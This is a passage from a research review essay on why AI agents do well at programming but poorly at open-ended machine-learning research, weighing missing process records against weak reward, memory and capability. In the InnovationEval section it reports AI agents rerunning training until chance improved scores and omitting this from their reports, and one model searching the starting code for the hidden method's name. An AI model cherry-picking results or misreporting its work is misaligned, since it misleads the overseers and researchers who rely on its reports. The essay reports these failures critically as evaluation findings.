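Here $\Delta t$ is the running time, $\hat{A}$ is the program's relative score, and the last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes program $a$ more likely in situation $s$. Training also gave partial credit to programs that loaded the data or trained a model before failing. With both changes, a three-billion-parameter model outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22% across 12 contests. The model trained on each contest separately, usually for one to three days, so the result shows that practice at a task helps but doesn't show that the model gained general research judgment.

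Speed also has value. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train agents to earn the most reward per unit of time. If a one-minute program gains two points and a ten-minute program gains five, their method favors the one-minute program because it gains 2 points a minute rather than 0.5. This makes sense while quick gains are available, but it could discourage an agent from running the slow experiment it needs once those gains run out.

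Every study described here also chose short tasks, from 25 minutes for Si and colleagues' pretraining runs to ten hours for PostTrainBench. Short tasks are attractive, according to Kourabi and Patel, because long experiments provide few rewards to learn from and leave expensive GPUs idle. Skills learned on short tasks may still transfer to longer ones. When Falck and colleagues gave agents up to eight hours and eight GPUs to replicate experiments at full size, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 on five of eight tasks.

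A score can also penalize good work regardless of its speed. In the linked-router project, tuning the old router removed most of the researchers' lead over it. A filter that kept the attempts with the biggest lead would have kept an attempt that skipped this tuning and discarded one that included it.

### What failed attempts are worth

Most filters discard failed attempts. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that training on whole failed attempts makes a model worse because it copies the mistakes. But in 20 failed attempts to fix software, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. The paper's method uses a language model to mark the bad steps and trains only on the others, and it outperformed training on successes alone. Zhong and colleagues similarly kept failed actions in the history the model saw but did not train it to produce them.

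*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) reuses failed attempts by changing the goal. An agent that failed at one task has often done another correctly, so a language model rewrites the instructions to match what the agent did. This method beat training on successes alone by 7.6–11.4% on web browsing and tool use. Relabeling 3,000 attempts cost less than $3.

This is riskier for research. The linked router failed to improve language models in general but succeeded on code, so its log could be relabeled as a successful attempt to improve a model's code. The individual steps would still be useful examples. But the new goal would depend on something the researchers learned only in week 6, which is hindsight leakage. A model trained on many such logs would also rarely see a project miss its goal.

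There is also evidence that leaving failures in an agent's history harms its later performance. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), adding invalid actions and their error messages to an agent's history reduced its later success by 1.9–3.8 percentage points more than adding neutral text of the same length. Training Qwen3-8B to make fewer such errors raised its success rate in one simulated environment from 31.2% to 41.2%. These failures were invalid commands, though, and an agent can learn much less from them than from a sound experiment with a disappointing result.

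A filter can keep null results if it checks whether the conclusion is correct instead of whether a score went up. *Fisher-R1* (2026) did this for statistical analysis, using synthetic problems with known answers. It kept 3,851 of the teacher model's 4,611 analyses, and an analysis that found no significant effect could pass if that was the right answer. Real research problems don't come with known answers, so a judge would have to decide whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

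A judge would also have to recognize when stopping was right. The filter in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) allows for this on command-line tasks, where an "honest stopping point at an unresolved obstacle" may still be a useful example. The linked-router researchers' choice in week 6 was harder to judge because nothing blocked their work.

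## Whether missing records explain the failures of research agents

AI agents are good at programming but much worse at deciding what to investigate or when to change direction. One explanation is that models learn from what people write down. Public repositories contain enormous amounts of code, often with its history and tests, but researchers rarely record why they chose one experiment over another. If this explanation is right, training agents on better records of these choices should make them better at research.

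A critic of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, argued that missing records could delay AI progress. In the scenario, a superhuman AI programmer appears by March 2027 and makes AI research five times as fast. The critic said such a programmer would have to work reliably on projects lasting months, which could mean keeping track of a million tokens or more. In the critic's view, a model could learn this only from records of long projects, with the drafts, results and feedback in order, and almost none are public. Models couldn't write useful examples themselves because they couldn't yet do the work. Companies would therefore have to collect records from people, which could delay progress by a few years to several decades.

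Part of this argument is weaker now that agents work for days at a time and log everything they do, as in the speedrun attempts that lasted over a week. It is stronger for work that nobody can score quickly, because choosing which of the agents' logs to learn from then takes the same judgment that the logs are supposed to teach.

The contrast between programming and research could also arise because tests can check code, while research decisions are hard to check. Since research decisions are also poorly documented, the contrast alone can't show which difference matters.

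### Two questions that agents could not answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on what agents get wrong. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

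One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables has been working with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents completed all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors started with. Their failures began when early results were disappointing. The table lists the five failures that Kirgis and colleagues identified, with a judgment on whether missing records could explain each one.

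| Failure | What happened | Could missing records explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging what is publishable | The agents relied on small, artificial or handpicked datasets. | Plausibly. Papers don't show how much evidence their authors wanted before dropping an idea. |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds. They mostly added caveats. | Partly. Many replies to reviewers are public, but they defend finished papers. |
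| Too little backtracking | One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never found a new one. | Plausibly. Papers leave out abandoned directions. |
| Poor use of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. | Probably not. Human records show how long work takes people. |
| Forgetting instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit. | No. The agents had the limit in writing. |

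Many exchanges between researchers and reviewers are public on OpenReview. Authors have only days to reply, so they tend to add a caveat or a small experiment. An agent that had learned from these exchanges might respond to criticism in much the same way. The record lacks the earlier conversations in which a colleague's objection makes researchers start again.

More human records could even make the budget problem worse. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learned from people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

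After a few signals failed, the agent working on tables argued that no detector of the kind it had looked for could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this inference "a huge leap". The setup may have encouraged this leap, since the agent had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software and saw many of the same failures. Sol did find a real dataset that suited the question, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for a larger test of the one it chose. The rerun makes it less likely that the software around Opus caused the failures.

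Two questions are still a small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Those biases could have affected the scores, but the agents' own reviewer raised many of the same objections to the papers.

### Inventing a method that people had already found

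The agents in the shadow evaluations had no number to improve. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that supplies one. Epoch AI's InnovationEval asks an agent to invent a way to improve a model after pretraining. It then compares the agent's gain with that of a recent human method the agent has never seen:

$$\text{share of the human gain} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

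If the baseline scored 50 and the human method 60, an agent's method that scored 51.5 would get 15%.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong baseline to beat and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35% on a generous reading, but Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times because Sol's method slowed training considerably. Even the smaller gain seems to have come from methods that Sol already knew.

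Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. This is a failure of honesty as well as judgment. A better record of how people do research might not fix it, since people also rerun experiments and report the best result.

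Fable 5 may have failed for a simpler reason than missing records. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, so the failure may understate what the underlying model could do. The limits can't have affected all such work, because Fable 5 came first in Prime Intellect's speedrun.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, scored higher, but still below SDPO. Both had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but stopped after several bad results. Their scores therefore measure how well a model can implement an idea from its training data, and aren't evidence that newer models are better at inventing one.

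Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. The failure to carry them out could be a lack of skill that no record would fix. But papers also omit the details that make a method work, and Fable 5.1 gave up at the point where records of the SDPO team's failed runs would have been most useful. Those records might have shown whether bad early results meant a bug, a poor setting or a bad idea.

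### Agreement with researchers is not correctness

Two tests from November 2026 compare the research directions models choose with those human researchers choose. This comparison is convenient because papers record some of the researchers' choices.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature from before 2026. They compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that people in the same four fields published between January and August 2026. A language model summarized each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The main score is the share of these parts in the human papers that also appear in a similar AI proposal, with rarer matches counting more. If a fraction $p_i$ of human papers share part $i$ with a similar human paper, that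 part has the weight

$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

A part that 90% of papers share would count 0.15, and one that only 5% share would count 4.3.

Human papers don't often match one another either, so Zhong and colleagues used the agreement among them as the standard. On average, the AI proposals reached 18% of that standard for ideas and 26% for cited literature. Models often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches.

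A proposal that matches no human paper could still be a good idea that nobody has tried. Zhong and colleagues checked this by having experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest, so a mismatch usually indicated a weaker proposal. But the experts probably share their field's preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals.

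The score is also a questionable measure of ability. In machine learning systems, with no topic assigned, Llama 4 Scout scored 4.3% for ideas and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 1.4%. Llama 4 Scout is more than a year older, and few people would expect it to be the better researcher. It may have scored higher because its proposals were vaguer and so easier to match.

Trehan and Chopra used a narrower test, with 80 pairs of possible next steps based on 19 machine learning papers. For each pair, a model read a project's goal and results, then chose between a next step the project's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. One project was an AI agent that searches biomedical papers. Its authors recommended giving the agent tools for following citations, and the alternative was to let experts approve or correct the agent's decisions. Either could be the better next step, and Trehan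 and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct.

The eight models chose the authors' step in both orders of presentation for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a pilot study, ten people chose it 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50% and their result isn't comparable with the models'. A rule that used no judgment and always picked the option closest in wording to the project's description would have agreed with the authors on 80% of the pairs, more than any of the models did.

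Process records would probably raise both scores, as code histories did when Gong and colleagues used them to predict researchers' next decisions. Models would then predict researchers better, but the experiments the models chose might be no more useful.

### Other explanations

Weak reward explains the pattern at least as well as missing records do, because agents have made good research decisions over long periods when they had a score. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues describe a system that improved a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no human in the loop. It changed the data and training recipe, launched runs and decided what to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public contest's leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000. Anthropic's automated researchers also beat experienced people on alignment benchmarks. Records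 of how people do this kind of work are as scarce as they are for most machine learning research, so the scarcity didn't prevent these results.

But InnovationEval also had a score, and the agents still failed. A score helps an agent choose among its attempts, but that doesn't help much if none of them contains a new idea. The weakness may come from training. A model can practice programming exercises millions of times, but one attempt at inventing a training method can take thousands of GPU-hours, so most models have probably had little practice at it.

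Limited memory explains some failures better than others. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four research projects that AI agents attempted, three of which failed. The agents lost track of earlier decisions and made up new settings instead of reading the ones in the plan. A shared settings file and a log of each session helped. Those agents used models from 2025, but agents in the shadow evaluations still forgot instructions.

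Memory, however, poorly explains why agents give up too early. One of the shadow-evaluation agents settled on its method after only five hours. A software fault erased much of the agents' working memory 14 times in one project and five times in the other, but Kirgis and colleagues saw no corresponding difference in quality. Trehan and Chopra describe another failure that fits missing records better. When a training run was slow, the coding agent treated the delay as an error and switched to a simpler method. Papers rarely mention how long their authors waited, but a run log would record it.

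More compute would probably not have gotten the two rejected papers accepted. The graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data, and both agents had money left. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. Still, the human authors used far more GPU time than the agents did, and a larger budget would have let GPT-5.6 Sol test its chosen method properly.

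Finally, the agents may fail because their models are not yet capable enough. Kirgis and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 did noticeably worse when it couldn't reason at length, and it is no longer among the strongest models. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026, and newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's test of research decisions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's own work, none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

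When newer models do better at research, outsiders can't easily tell whether the cause is greater capability or better records. The leading companies don't say whether they train on their researchers' logs, so private records may already be one reason for the improvement.

### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics helps separate the effects of missing records from those of weak reward, because mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts but anyone with the right training or software can check a finished proof. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 Pro on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Trehan and Chopra quote them as saying that models are often too confident in existing methods. This didn't surprise Sawhney and Sellke, since explanations of why an obvious strategy fails are "largely absent" from the literature.

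AI proved major open conjectures in mathematics in 2026, and software verified many of the proofs step by step. Mathematics also lacks records of how its research is done, so this suggests that missing records alone are not enough to hold AI back.

A proof checker lets a model produce its own record of failures. The checker rejects most of the model's attempts, and reinforcement learning trains the model on the rest. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* compares this to natural selection and argues that the process can create new knowledge instead of only recombining what people wrote.

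The reliability of the checker matters most when success is rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$$

and a perfect checker will find it. A reviewer who wrongly accepts just 1% of failures would approve about 30 bad attempts along with the three good ones expected on average. A research agent whose ideas get that kind of review can't make progress just by trying more of them.

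| | Quick, reliable check | No quick, reliable check |
|---|---|---|
| **Good records of the process** | Programming: agents do well | Almost no examples in machine learning |
| **Few records of the process** | Mathematical proofs and many benchmark contests: agents do well | Open-ended machine learning research: agents do badly |

Agents do well wherever there is a quick check, with or without good records. This is strong evidence that a model can manage without records of failure when it has a checker. But collecting better records would move machine learning research into the top right cell, where there are good records but no quick check, and there is almost no evidence about that case. Records could be valuable there because the model would have no other way to learn which choices were good.

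Mathematics differs from machine learning in other ways. A published proof contains every important step of the final argument, while a machine learning paper often omits details that the result depends on. Attempting a proof takes only the model's own computing time, but testing an idea about training may require a large experiment. And people had already decided that the famous conjectures were worth proving, so these successes are little evidence of whether AI can choose a good problem.

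### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would extend the comparison Air Street Press proposed. One copy of a model would study the papers and final code from several hundred projects, and another would study the same material and the process records. The first copy would get extra papers so that both read the same amount of text. Each copy would then work on new, unpublished questions, and the original authors would grade the results without knowing which copy produced them.

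This comparison would test only the value of records. Testing the other explanations would require further changes, one at a time.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Add process records to the training data | Better work on open-ended questions |
| Weak reward | Train on expert grades for many attempts | A larger gain than from adding records |
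| Limited memory | Show the agent a decision from day four with a short summary of the project | A better choice than the agent makes after working through all four days |
| Too little compute | Give the agent a larger budget | Better papers from the same model |
| Limited capability | Train a larger model on the same data | Fewer of the same failures |

Several explanations could be right at once. For instance, records might help only a model that can remember what it learns over a long project. The most informative version would therefore also combine some of these changes.

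It would take far more than two questions. Suppose the authors would accept 10% of the papers from the copy without records and 25% of those from the copy with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, each copy would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.25\times0.75)}{(0.25-0.10)^2} \approx 97$$

questions. At $3,000 per attempt, the model use alone would cost nearly $600,000, and experts would have to spend days on each paper. Scores out of six would probably reveal a difference with fewer questions than a simple accept or reject. A large AI company could afford this and may already have suitable records, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

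A much cheaper test could build on InnovationEval. One agent would get the SDPO paper, and another would get the paper plus the human team's code history and run logs, if the team agreed to share them. If only the second agent matched SDPO, the missing details would matter for that method. Testing whether models can learn general judgment from such records would still require projects they hadn't seen.
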